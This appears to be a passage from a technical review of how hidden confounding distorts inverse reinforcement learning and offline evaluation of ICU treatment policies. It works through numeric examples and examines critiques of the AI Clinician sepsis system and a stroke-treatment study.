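| Patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | What doctors do |
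|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (half of all patients) | 60% | 40% | Always treat |
| Mild (the other half) | 92% | 90% | Never treat |

Suppose the doctors value survival at *R* points and subtract *c* points for the side effects of treatment. Treating a severe patient gains 0.20*R* and treating a mild one gains 0.02*R*, so the doctors' decisions are optimal if *c* lies between 0.02*R* and 0.20*R*. Even a complete record of these decisions could not narrow that range.

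All the treated patients were severe cases, so 60% of them survived, compared with 90% of the untreated patients, who were all mild cases. If the record omits severity, treatment seems to lower survival by 30 percentage points, yet doctors gave it to half of their patients.

In the softmax model, doctors choose an option half the time only if it is worth exactly as much as the alternative. Let *b* be the value that doctors place on treating, apart from its effect on survival. The correct value is −*c*, but the analyst calculates

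0.60*R* + *b* = 0.90*R*, so *b* = 0.30*R*.

This has the wrong sign. Doctors who saw treatment as a burden now appear to want it for its own sake, enough to give it even if it reduced survival by 25 points. Anyone who used this reward with the correct survival rates would treat every patient. For a mild patient, treatment would score 0.92*R* + 0.30*R* = 1.22*R*, against 0.90*R* for no treatment.

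Suppose the analyst instead takes the effects from a randomised trial, in which severe and mild patients are equally likely to be treated. Average survival is then 76% with treatment and 65% without it:

0.76*R* + *b* = 0.65*R*, so *b* = −0.11*R*.

The sign is now right, and the inferred cost falls within the true range. But the model still describes the doctors as indifferent between treating and not treating, when in fact they sorted their patients perfectly.

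The inferred sign is also right partly by luck, because the softmax scale drops out of the calculation when exactly half the patients are treated. If 80% of patients were severe and therefore treated, the average benefit in the trial would be 16.4 points. With α = 1 and *R* = 5, the inferred value would be *b* = ln 4 − 0.164 × 5, or about +0.57. The doctors would again appear to like treatment for its own sake, even though the analyst had the average effect right.

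### Telling the two errors apart

The record and the trial give different survival rates because they average over different patients. Writing *z* for severity, the two calculations are:

- Record: Σ_z P(survive | treated, *z*) P(*z* | treated) = 0.60 × 1 + 0.92 × 0 = 60%
- Trial: Σ_z P(survive | treated, *z*) P(*z*) = 0.60 × ½ + 0.92 × ½ = 76%

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos make the same point about models of how patients respond to treatment. A model fitted to the record weights each hidden condition by how common it was among patients who received a given treatment. A new policy without access to the condition would give the treatment to a different mix of patients, so the model would mispredict the policy's results.

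In the example with equal groups, misestimated effects account for the difference between −0.11*R* and 0.30*R*. Replacing the recorded survival rates with those from the trial removes that error, but the analyst will still misread the choices without knowing what the doctors saw when they made them. Better outcome models, such as those of Bica and Chang and their colleagues, are therefore of limited help to IRL, because even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not show why one patient received treatment and another did not.

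In the bed shortage described earlier, the analyst misreads the choices even though the recorded survival rates for each treatment are accurate.

### How the errors grow over a stay

Clinicians in intensive care make many decisions about each patient, and a hidden sign often persists from one decision to the next. If each patient's pressure in the example of treatments A and B stays either low or not low for ten steps, a quarter of the patients receive A ten times in a row and the rest receive B ten times. The softmax model treats each step as a separate draw, so it gives ten A's in a row a probability of 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. It also predicts that 94% of patients will receive some mixture of A and B, when none do.

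An analyst who looks at whole stays would notice the discrepancy and could correct the predictions by adding the previous treatment to the state. But the inferred objective would then favour continuing whatever the patient was already receiving, which the doctors weren't aiming for either.

Misestimated effects can grow even faster. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example in which treatment has no effect. A hidden factor, present in half the patients, determines the outcome, which can be read as survival, and makes treatment slightly more likely at every step. Suppose the chance of treatment is 58.6% for patients with the factor and 41.4% for the others. After one decision, 58.6% of treated patients survive and 41.4% of untreated ones do, so treatment seems to raise survival by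 17 percentage points.

Each further treatment multiplies the odds that the patient has the factor by about 1.41. After ten steps, survivors therefore outnumber deaths by 32 to 1 among patients treated at every step, and the ratio is reversed among patients never treated. As a result, a treatment with no effect seems to raise survival from 3% to 97%.

The inferred objective changes with these estimates. In this example, the true penalty for treating is zero, and doctors are just as likely to treat at all ten steps as at none. Because treatment seems to save nearly everyone, an IRL model that compares whole courses of treatment would account for how often doctors withhold it by assigning ten treatments a total penalty of 0.94*R*, almost the whole value of a life. For one decision, the inferred penalty would be 0.17*R*.

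Small errors in a copied policy can also take a patient, or a robot, into situations that the expert never encountered. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested this with simulated robots in mazes, where wind and other hidden factors affected the demonstrations. A copying method that used suitable variables achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate on routes of about 300 steps, 71.2% on routes of about 700, and 30.8% on routes of more than 1,000, though the longest task also used a different robot. Methods that ignored the hidden factors failed almost completely. A three-day hospital stay has only 72 hourly decisions, so this drift may be milder there.

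### Why more patients do not help

In the severity example, with 1,000 patients, half of them treated, chance variation in the survival rates would put the analyst's estimate of *b* between about 0.25*R* and 0.35*R*. With a million patients, the range would narrow to 0.298*R* to 0.302*R*, making the analyst more confident of the wrong answer.

A different hospital could produce the same record. Suppose all its patients are alike, treatment actually lowers survival from 90% to 60%, and doctors treat half of the patients at random because they value treating at 0.30*R*. Its database would show the same treatment and survival rates as the database of the hospital with careful doctors. The analyst could not tell the two apart by adding more patients, and would need information from elsewhere, such as a trial, the clinical notes or the doctors themselves.

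Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove a general result of this kind by constructing pairs of environments that generate identical data despite having different hidden factors and decision-makers. A new policy would perform differently in the two environments, by an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Even unlimited data can therefore give only a range for the policy's value. The range is useful only if the analyst can put a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences decisions, and they can't get that limit from the same data.

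These results concern the value of policies, but they apply to IRL too, because most methods rely on estimated effects of treatment.

### Why a copy can still predict well

A behaviour cloning model would pass the usual tests in these examples. For treatments A and B, it gives B a probability of 75%, which is how often doctors at that hospital will choose it. No model with the same inputs could predict their choices better, on old patients or new ones. Predicting the average decision requires only that the mix of patients and the doctors' habits stay the same.

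The match rate can also be high if the hidden sign affects only a few decisions. Benac and colleagues tested standard IRL on simulated routes that forked left or right according to a hidden instruction. It matched 67.9% of decisions near the fork and almost all elsewhere. In their cancer simulator, a model that received only the month of treatment still matched 87.9% of the expert's decisions, because most patients followed a similar schedule.

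Good predictions also don't guarantee good treatment. In the severity example, the cloned policy treats a random half of patients. This matches the doctors' treatment rate, but average survival falls from 75% to 70.5%, or 45 more deaths per 1,000 patients. A simple off-policy evaluation would miss this drop because it would average the recorded survival rates of 60% and 90% and predict 75%, the same as under the doctors.

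*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates the same failure with drivers filmed by a drone. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show. In a simplified version, a perfect copy of their recorded behaviour scores 0.5, while the drivers score 1.

IRL does no better in a similar example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026). Drivers accelerate only when the car in front isn't slowing down, so in the record both accelerating and holding back always end well. The analyst would calculate that any policy performs as well as the drivers, including one that always accelerates, but on the road that policy would earn half the drivers' reward.

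### When copying works

Copying doctors' decisions can still work when something is missing from the record. Zhang and colleagues derived the exact condition for a single decision, using a causal diagram, which shows which factors influence which others. There must be a set of recorded variables such that, among patients who are alike on them, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how each patient would respond to treatment. If such variables exist, a copy that uses them will do as well as the doctors. If none exist, the diagram alone cannot guarantee this, although the numbers in the data sometimes still make it possible.

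Hidden severity fails this test because severe patients respond differently and doctors choose accordingly. A bed shortage that affects only the choice passes it.

Recorded variables can sometimes stand in for the missing sign. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a driver who responds to car horns. The training data have no sound, but they show the cars in front, behind and to the side, which together determine whether a horn sounds. A policy trained to imitate the driver can therefore match the driver perfectly. Without the side cameras, it scores 0.5 instead of 1. Similarly, leaving a nurse's worry out of hospital data would do no harm if the recorded vital signs fully determined it. This seems unlikely to hold in general, because nurses often describe worry before the vital signs change.

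Kumor and colleagues also extended the condition to several decisions in a row. An early mistake is harmless if later decisions can make it irrelevant. For example, a slightly wrong first dose may not matter if it wears off quickly and staff can set the next dose from recorded readings alone. But they give a case where the expert's second decision is right only in combination with the first, which depended on a hidden factor. A copy then earns 0.5 instead of 1, even though it has all the information the expert used for the second decision.

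Benac and colleagues credit Ruan and colleagues with extending this work to reward-based imitation in 2023. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that an analyst doing IRL should use a set of variables that passes the test and from which nothing can be removed. The record is then enough to calculate the outcomes of any policy that uses only those variables.

Adding variables can make matters worse. In one of Tagor and colleagues' mazes, a compass reading depends on both the hidden wind and the robot's hidden orientation. A copy that uses the compass learns to turn when the wind blows a certain way, and hits walls when the wind changes. Avoiding such variables requires a correct causal diagram, and nobody can be sure of having one in intensive care.

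### When the objective itself survives

The conditions above protect the performance of a copied policy, but they don't ensure that the inferred reward is the doctors' own. The IRL method of Bareinboim and colleagues chooses the reward that makes the copy look worst compared with the expert. Preparing for this worst case protects performance whatever the expert wanted, so the method doesn't need to identify the expert's actual reward. With the bed shortage, for example, a copy would serve patients as well as the doctors did even if the inferred objective were wrong.

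To recover the objective, the analyst needs both correct treatment effects and a correct account of the choices. This is simplest when the missing sign does not influence the choice. Suppose the doctors in the severity example couldn't tell severe patients from mild ones, and treated half of all patients at random because they thought the average benefit just balanced the cost. The record would then show the true averages of 76% and 65%, and the analyst would correctly infer a cost of 0.11*R*. Recovery is also possible if the recorded data fully determine the sign, or if the hidden reasons meet the conditions described by Rawat and Rust. In every case, the analyst still has to choose among the many rewards that fit the same decisions.

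When treatment involves several decisions, a missing sign can still distort the inferred objective even if nobody acts on it. Suppose half of all patients respond to a drug at the first dose, the other half never respond, and nobody recovers without it. Doctors can't tell who will respond, so at each of two steps they toss a coin to decide whether to give the drug. The state records only whether a patient's pressure is still low.

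Of 100 patients, 75 still have low pressure at the second step, including 25 responders who all missed the first dose. The drug therefore works for a third of this group. A model based on the current state would predict that giving everyone two doses helps 50% at the first step and a third of the rest at the second, for a total of 67%. The true figure is 50%, because anyone who didn't respond to the first dose won't respond to the second. Adding past treatments to the state would fix this example. Kausik and colleagues prove that a standard method of off-policy evaluation can make such errors even when data are unlimited and decisions ignore the hidden factor, and that the worst-case error grows with the number of steps.

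Hidden information does less damage if it affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that this may be true of the first antibiotic decision in sepsis, when a patient arrives with other, unrecorded illnesses and staff then follow standard protocols. In their simulation, giving antibiotics immediately remained better than withholding them unless hidden factors could change the odds of treatment by a factor of more than about 5.6. The assumption that hidden information affects only one decision is much less plausible for vasopressors, because a patient's appearance, a nurse's worry or an agreement about comfort care can influence the dose at every step.

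## What went wrong when treatment policies were learned from the same records?

Offline reinforcement learning avoids one of the problems described so far, because researchers specify the reward instead of inferring it. But they still have to work out from the records what each treatment does and estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that no doctor followed. Both steps can go badly wrong. The best-known case is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor for sepsis.

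### What the AI Clinician's developers claimed

A team led from Imperial College London published the system in 2018. It learned from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, and the team tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. They split as much as 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar readings into 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward at the last step was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and every earlier step had a reward of zero.

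The program counted how often each treatment in each state led to every other state, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. From these counts, it calculated the treatment with the highest expected reward in every state. The result depends on the choice of training patients and on the clustering, so the team built 500 versions and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit.

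In the other hospitals, where the outcome was survival to discharge instead of 90-day survival, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. The system recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the 17% of the time that clinicians gave them.

The AI Clinician's figure of 84.5 is suspiciously high. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 100 is worth about 87 at the start of a stay if stays lasted about 14 steps, as they did in MIMIC-III. The clinicians' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1.4%, but better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths.

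### Counting only the patients who match

These values came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how patients would have fared under a different policy. The usual method is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the basic formula:

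V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ, with *w*ₙ = Πₜ π_e(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / π_b(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)

*R*ₙ is the total reward for patient *n*, π_e is the policy under evaluation, and π_b is the clinicians' policy, which the analyst has to estimate. Suppose a patient received two treatments, both of which π_e would have recommended with certainty. If clinicians choose the first treatment 50% of the time in the patient's state at the time, and the second 20%, the patient's weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 10. If either treatment had differed from the recommendation, the weight would be zero.

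The estimate is right on average if the states contain everything that matters and π_b is correct. But a patient counts only if the clinicians' decisions match the new policy's at every step. If the new policy agreed with clinicians on 70% of decisions, independently at each step, only about 37 of 3,855 patients (1%) would match over 13 steps.

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, used 3,855 patients from a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort of 19,275 as a test set. On average, 25 of these patients had a weight above zero. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

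The number of patients who effectively contribute to an estimate is called the effective sample size. Gottesman and colleagues counted patients with nonzero weights, but a common alternative also allows for unequal weights:

*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because that single patient has about half of the total weight.

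With so few matches, the basic formula gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of ±100. Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. This keeps the estimate within range, but it is still an average over the few patients who matched.

The developers also had their policy choose a different treatment 1% of the time, so that a mismatch would not remove a patient entirely. But that 1% is split among 24 alternatives, so a mismatch still cuts the patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 compared with a match on an equally common treatment.

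### Why doing nothing scored so well

Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 runs in the AI Clinician's published results, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar result with one of their estimators.

Suppose 500 patients are mildly ill and 500 are severely ill, and doctors leave 80% of the mild patients and 1% of the severe ones untreated. That leaves 400 mild patients and five severe ones from whom to estimate how all 1,000 would do without treatment. If the state includes severity, each of these mild patients gets a weight of 1.25 and each severe patient a weight of 100, so both groups correctly count as 500. If the state omits severity, all 405 patients get the same weight, and 99% of the estimate comes from mild cases.

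The estimate also fails if the state includes severity but every severe patient received a drug at some point, because there are then no severe patients who never received one to reweight. The high score for doing nothing can therefore come from confounding, a lack of data, or both.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answer critics of the policy they developed in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They accept the result and explain that the method discards everyone who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest patients. They argue that the policy did not benefit from this bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave.

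This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the AI Clinician scored best by recommending no treatment, but it does not make the score reliable. The method favours any policy whose matching patients are healthier than average, and we can't tell from the average dose which patients matched. In the experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, the matching patients' stays were less than a third of the usual length. An estimator that ranks giving no treatment above ordinary care for sepsis provides weak evidence for any other policy.

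As a second piece of evidence, the developers plotted mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the system recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was close to zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three curves had the same U shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

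For the no-treatment policy, the gap is the dose given. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies produce nearly the same curve because most doses are tiny compared with the largest ones. Each nonzero dose level covers a quarter of the doses given, so unless a policy recommends the top level, its recommendation is close to zero on the scale of the plot. This is confounding by severity, and it can occur even when severity is recorded, because the plot does not adjust for any measurements.

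Komorowski and colleagues point out that the plot also averages the gaps over a stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counts as a perfect match. They therefore added a plot of the total absolute gap, which keeps opposite gaps from cancelling out but does not remove the confounding.

### Where the data run out

The learned policies in the study by Gottesman and colleagues tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no such patients who went untreated, so the algorithm had very little data for estimating how they would fare. An optimistic estimate was enough to make minimal treatment look better than aggressive treatment, which had poor recorded results.

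A complete record of what the doctors knew would not solve this problem, because doctors rarely leave patients with very high organ failure scores untreated. But information missing from the record could make the problem worse. When one of these patients received little treatment, it may have been because the doctor could see that the patient was recovering.

The same lack of data makes a model's own predictions too hopeful. Gottesman and colleagues also estimated the value of their policy by using a model fitted to the training data. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the value at mortality *m* is roughly

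*V* ≈ 0.95¹³ × 100 × (1 − 2*m*)

The actual mortality of 21% gives a value of 30, and zero mortality gives 51. The model's estimates reached 70, which would be possible only if every patient survived and stays were about half as long.

These estimates are high because the algorithm picks the best result in every state. Suppose three patients in one state received an unusual dose and all survived. At a mortality of 21%, this would happen about half the time even if the dose did nothing. With five patients, it would happen 31% of the time. Across 25 treatments and hundreds of states, many such results occur by chance, and the algorithm counts them as real effects. IRL methods that estimate *Q* by taking the maximum over all treatments, as Yu and colleagues did for ventilation, are open to the same error.

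The AI Clinician had little training data for each combination of state and treatment. Its 13,666 training admissions supplied roughly 197,000 steps, an average of about ten per combination. Many combinations had far fewer, because clinicians use some treatments much more than others.

### States that change with the random seed

Gottesman and colleagues then tested how much the policy depends on how patients are grouped. They sorted the steps into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points. The data and algorithm stayed the same, but the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. A doctor using such a system would usually get different advice after a change unrelated to the patient.

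A patient near the boundary between two clusters can have different neighbours each time the records are clustered. The recommended treatment then depends on what happened to those neighbours, often to only a handful of them. Using more clusters makes the patients in each one more alike but leaves fewer of them to learn from. The AI Clinician's comparison with clinicians was also sensitive to clustering. When its developers re-estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings, the system's lower confidence limit exceeded the clinicians' upper limit in 66.4% of the clusterings.

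A state based only on current readings also loses the patient's history, so, as Jeter and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish a deteriorating patient from a recovering one with the same blood pressure. The four-hour averages discussed earlier add to the problem. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that off-policy evaluation can fail to detect the harm from fixed time intervals.

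Restricting the treatments an algorithm can choose from causes a different error. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only whether to intubate, it chose intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors as options.

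### The patient with untreated low pressure

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system from its published description, because the code was not yet available. They used data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluid and vasopressors, with one-hour steps. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during a 15-hour period, although the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of that time. They blame several features of the design, including the reward, which gave no credit for restoring blood pressure.

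Komorowski and colleagues object that the reconstruction was a different model trained on a small, selected group, and that a single "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing. They are right that the reconstruction cannot show how often the original system made such recommendations. It also included only patients who received both treatments, which left out many cases in which the doctor's main decision was whether to start a drug.

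The clinicians themselves had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues think external factors probably explain this, and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data. But they say they had not excluded such patients from their own data. If something outside the record explains this patient's treatment, the same may be true of other patients whose records the AI Clinician learned from.

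Rewarding only survival is easier to defend. Patients care about surviving, and trials have shown that improving a short-term measure such as blood pressure or urine output can lead to worse survival. In principle, a system rewarded only for survival will learn to raise blood pressure whenever doing so saves lives, but it needs enough data to connect a dose in the first hours with a death weeks later. Leaving out intermediate rewards is therefore a fault mainly because the data are sparse, although rewarding survival alone also ignores disability and comfort.

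In the first of the reply's two further checks, the developers simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. A model built by counting transitions reproduces these two averages almost automatically, because the flow of simulated patients into and out of each state matches the recorded flow. The totals would agree even if the researchers had assigned patients to states at random. The check also provides no evidence about what would happen under a different policy.

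In 513 of the 750 states in the second check, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment that the system recommended. Most of its recommendations were therefore treatments that clinicians sometimes gave. But evaluating a policy requires whole courses of treatment that match it. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment 20% of the time at each step, only about one patient in 3,000 would match for five steps in a row.

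Some of the criticisms were mistaken. According to the reply, about 10.4% of patients in the second database had sepsis. Jeter and colleagues calculated 83.5% after leaving out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection. The system learned its policies from the transition counts, and the developers used importance sampling to choose among those policies and evaluate them, but Jeter and colleagues wrote as if importance sampling had taught the system to avoid treating difficult patients.

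In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that four-hour steps are coarse, and stress that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. This answers the concern that hospitals might adopt it. But they had also claimed in the original publication that the system's treatments were reliably better on average than the clinicians', and they add little evidence for that claim.

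### How much of this was confounding?

One way to separate the causes is to ask which faults would remain if the record contained everything the clinicians knew.

| Fault | Main cause | With a complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal treatment for the sickest patients | Almost no comparable patients went untreated | Would remain |
| Predicted values that imply no deaths | The algorithm selects lucky results from small groups | Would remain |
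| 26% agreement after new clustering | Arbitrary groups with few patients per treatment | Would remain unless the states improved |
| Overuse of intubation | No other treatment available to the algorithm | Would remain |
| High score for giving no drugs | Healthier patients avoid drugs, and few severe patients match | Would shrink, but only if the states used the information and some severe patients went untreated |
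| Lowest mortality near the recommended dose | Sicker patients get higher doses | Would remain unless the plot adjusted for severity |

Most of the documented faults would therefore have occurred even without hidden information. These tests were not designed to find hidden confounding, so they don't show that it was small. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names patients' appearance as an unrecorded cue that can make aggressive treatment seem harmful, as hidden severity did in the earlier example.

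The AI Clinician's developers tried to account for one hidden confounder, the withdrawal of treatment described earlier. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data, and died within the next 24 hours. But because this rule depends on the outcome, it could also exclude patients who died after a doctor stopped the drug too early, while keeping similar patients who survived. The exclusion could therefore make stopping vasopressors look safer than it was.

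Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, tested the same sepsis set-up with a check that medical statisticians use routinely. The check tests whether weighting has removed the differences in recorded measurements between patients who received different treatments.

With all 25 treatments, the weights improved this balance for only the first two steps in the test data. When the treatments were restricted to fluid, the improvement lasted four steps. Limiting the largest weights, a common way to stabilise the estimates, seemed to help throughout, but over long stays it gave almost every patient the same weight, which is equivalent to not weighting. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the earlier studies are at high risk of bias or the check is too noisy to judge them, and that in either case the studies cannot be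 called statistically robust.

They also present balance as a test for hidden confounding, which seems too optimistic. For a single decision, a correct model of how treatment depends on the recorded measurements will balance those measurements even if other relevant information is missing. A failed check is therefore better evidence of a poor model or too few patients than of an unrecorded clinical sign. A study could pass the check and still have results biased by something unrecorded, such as a nurse's worry about a patient.

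### Random doses that beat the doctors

Later studies mostly kept the AI Clinician's set-up but used newer algorithms and different rewards. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined in *Position* whether the choice of evaluation method affects the conclusions. They compared ten policies on the MIMIC-III sepsis data using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, with five repetitions of each combination, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The policies included learned ones, behaviour cloning, and naive ones such as random doses, no drugs and the maximum dose for everyone.

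One of the rewards used an early warning score, which rises as vital signs become more abnormal. Under this reward, the clinicians' own treatment scored −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gave −3.79 for a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Random doses scored −3.84, and another naive policy had the best result, −3.78. A researcher who tested only the deep Q-network could have reported an improvement on the doctors without seeing that naive policies did about as well.

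Doubly robust estimation did no better. It combines importance weights with a model of outcomes, and should be accurate if either is correct. But its estimated value for giving every patient the maximum dose was −0.19, far above the clinicians' −4.39. Luo and colleagues suspect that both the weights and the model were wrong.

They attribute much of the problem to rare treatments. A patient gets a large weight when clinicians seldom choose the treatment that patient received, and the estimates of the clinicians' policy are worst for these treatments. If the true probability of a treatment is 2% and the model estimates 1%, the patient's weight doubles, and such errors multiply over a stay. Adjusting the model so that its probabilities better matched actual frequencies made the largest weights even larger.

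The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network won most often with a reward based on the early warning score, while conservative Q-learning, a more cautious algorithm, won most often with a reward for survival. When the reward combined survival with changes in organ failure and lactate, behaviour cloning won more often than any of the reinforcement learning algorithms. Luo and colleagues still see promise in some subgroups where a learned policy did well on nearly every measure. But with 12 subgroups and so many comparisons, some good results would appear by chance.

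*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) still uses the basic design, although a language model proposes the treatments. The method chooses among the same 25 actions, learns from MIMIC-III and relies on off-policy evaluation, with 500 test patients.

### A reward that contained the patient's prognosis

Sepsis data are difficult partly because each patient's treatment involves so many decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied a simpler problem, the choice of drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. It had only two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, and six treatment options. The data came from a Korean registry of 129,033 admissions, and the main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after guidelines changed in 2018.

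Even so, importance sampling had an effective sample size of just 93.6 patients. Rhee therefore relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly updates the value of each treatment:

*Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *r* + γ Σ_b π(*b*|*s*′) *Q*(*s*′,*b*)

This method resembles the fitted Q-iteration described earlier, but it uses the value of the next treatment the evaluated policy would choose instead of the maximum value over all treatments. The learning algorithms' estimates of their own policies' values were 5 to 131 times higher than this method's estimates.

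Rhee first compared five families of algorithms under one reward, and none did better than the physicians. The study covered 14 rewards in all, but the main experiments with them used only conservative Q-learning. The outcome was disability after three months or a year, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). For the adjusted rewards, Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from information available before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Some rewards also included a penalty for worsening in the first 72 hours.

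| Final outcome in the reward | Penalty for early worsening | Estimated gain over physicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, unadjusted | None | +0.0069 (0.0001 to 0.014) |
| Three months, unadjusted | Unadjusted | +0.0101 (0.006 to 0.014) |
| Three months, adjusted | None | +0.0033 (−0.001 to 0.008) |
| Three months, adjusted | Unadjusted | −0.0065 (−0.011 to −0.002) |
| Three months, adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 (−0.002 to 0.007) |
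| One year, unadjusted | None | +0.0133 (0.006 to 0.020) |
| One year, adjusted | None | −0.0004 (−0.005 to 0.004) |

One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so even the gain of 0.0101 was only about 6% of a point. But its *p*-value was 0.0002, so it could easily have been mistaken for a real improvement.

Rhee calculated a very high E-value for the gain, 18.37, but this mainly reflects statistical precision. An E-value measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away, so a high value suggests that the result is robust to hidden confounding. But the formula used the gain divided by its standard error. More patients would make the estimate more precise and raise the E-value, even if the gain stayed just as tiny.

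Rhee's explanation is that the unadjusted reward mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival. If the sickest patients tend to get a certain drug, the model may attribute their disability to the drug and learn a policy that uses it less.

This cannot be the whole explanation. Treatment does not change how ill a patient was on arrival, so subtracting the predicted outcome lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. With perfect evaluation, the adjustment would not change the best policy or its advantage over the physicians. The unadjusted three-month rewards also contained extra terms for death and for very good recovery, which may account for part of the difference. The rest must come from errors in learning or evaluating the policies, such as a failure to separate severity from treatment. The prediction also used 743 baseline features while the policy's state had 421, so the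 adjustment may have corrected for some information that the state omitted.

The adjusted results don't rule out a better policy. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, and most patients in these hospitals already received treatment in line with guidelines. But the comparison is a useful check for other studies. If subtracting each patient's predicted outcome changes a policy's estimated advantage, the evaluation has not fully separated the effect of treatment from the patient's prognosis.

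## Can the missing information be measured or recovered?

Rhee's comparison can show that an evaluation has gone wrong, but not how much information the record lacks or what that information was. Researchers have tried several ways to find out. The least ambitious is to measure how much is missing without trying to recover it.

### The smallest change that explains the decisions

Benac and colleagues assume that clinicians treated patients nearly optimally, given what they knew. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, starts with the reward function that standard IRL fits to all patients. For each intensive care stay, it finds the smallest change to that function that would make the recorded treatments look optimal. They take the size of this change as a measure of how much information might be missing.

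The reward for stay *n* is

*r*(*z*ₙ,*x*,*a*) = *r̄*(*x*,*a*) + Σₖ κ(*x*,μₖ) *z*ₙ,ₖ,ₐ

Here *x* is the recorded state and *r̄* is the reward shared by all stays. The μₖ are reference points among the recorded states. The function κ is close to 1 when the patient's state is near reference point *k*, and falls towards 0 as the state moves away. The number *z*ₙ,ₖ,ₐ raises or lowers the reward for treatment *a* near that point, for this stay only. One patient's formula might therefore include a bonus for vasopressors at moderately low blood pressure, while another patient with the same readings gets no bonus. The size of the change is the sum of the absolute values of all the *z* numbers for the stay:

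‖*z*ₙ‖₁ = Σₖ Σₐ |*z*ₙ,ₖ,ₐ|

In this formula *z* enters the reward directly, with no learned weight multiplying it. With such a weight, the program could make *z* tiny and the weight huge without changing any decision, so the size of *z* would mean nothing. Each number also counts once per stay, however many decisions it influences. This suits a fact such as frailty, which is one piece of information even if it affects care for days.

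In the first phase of training, the program sets every *z* to zero and learns *r̄* and the *Q* values together, using the base step described earlier. In the second phase, it freezes *r̄* and adjusts *z*, the reference points and *Q* to make the recorded treatments more probable. A penalty keeps *z* small, because otherwise *z* could encode the whole list of treatments the patient received. Another penalty keeps *Q* near its first-phase values when *z* is zero, so that any improvement has to come from *z*.

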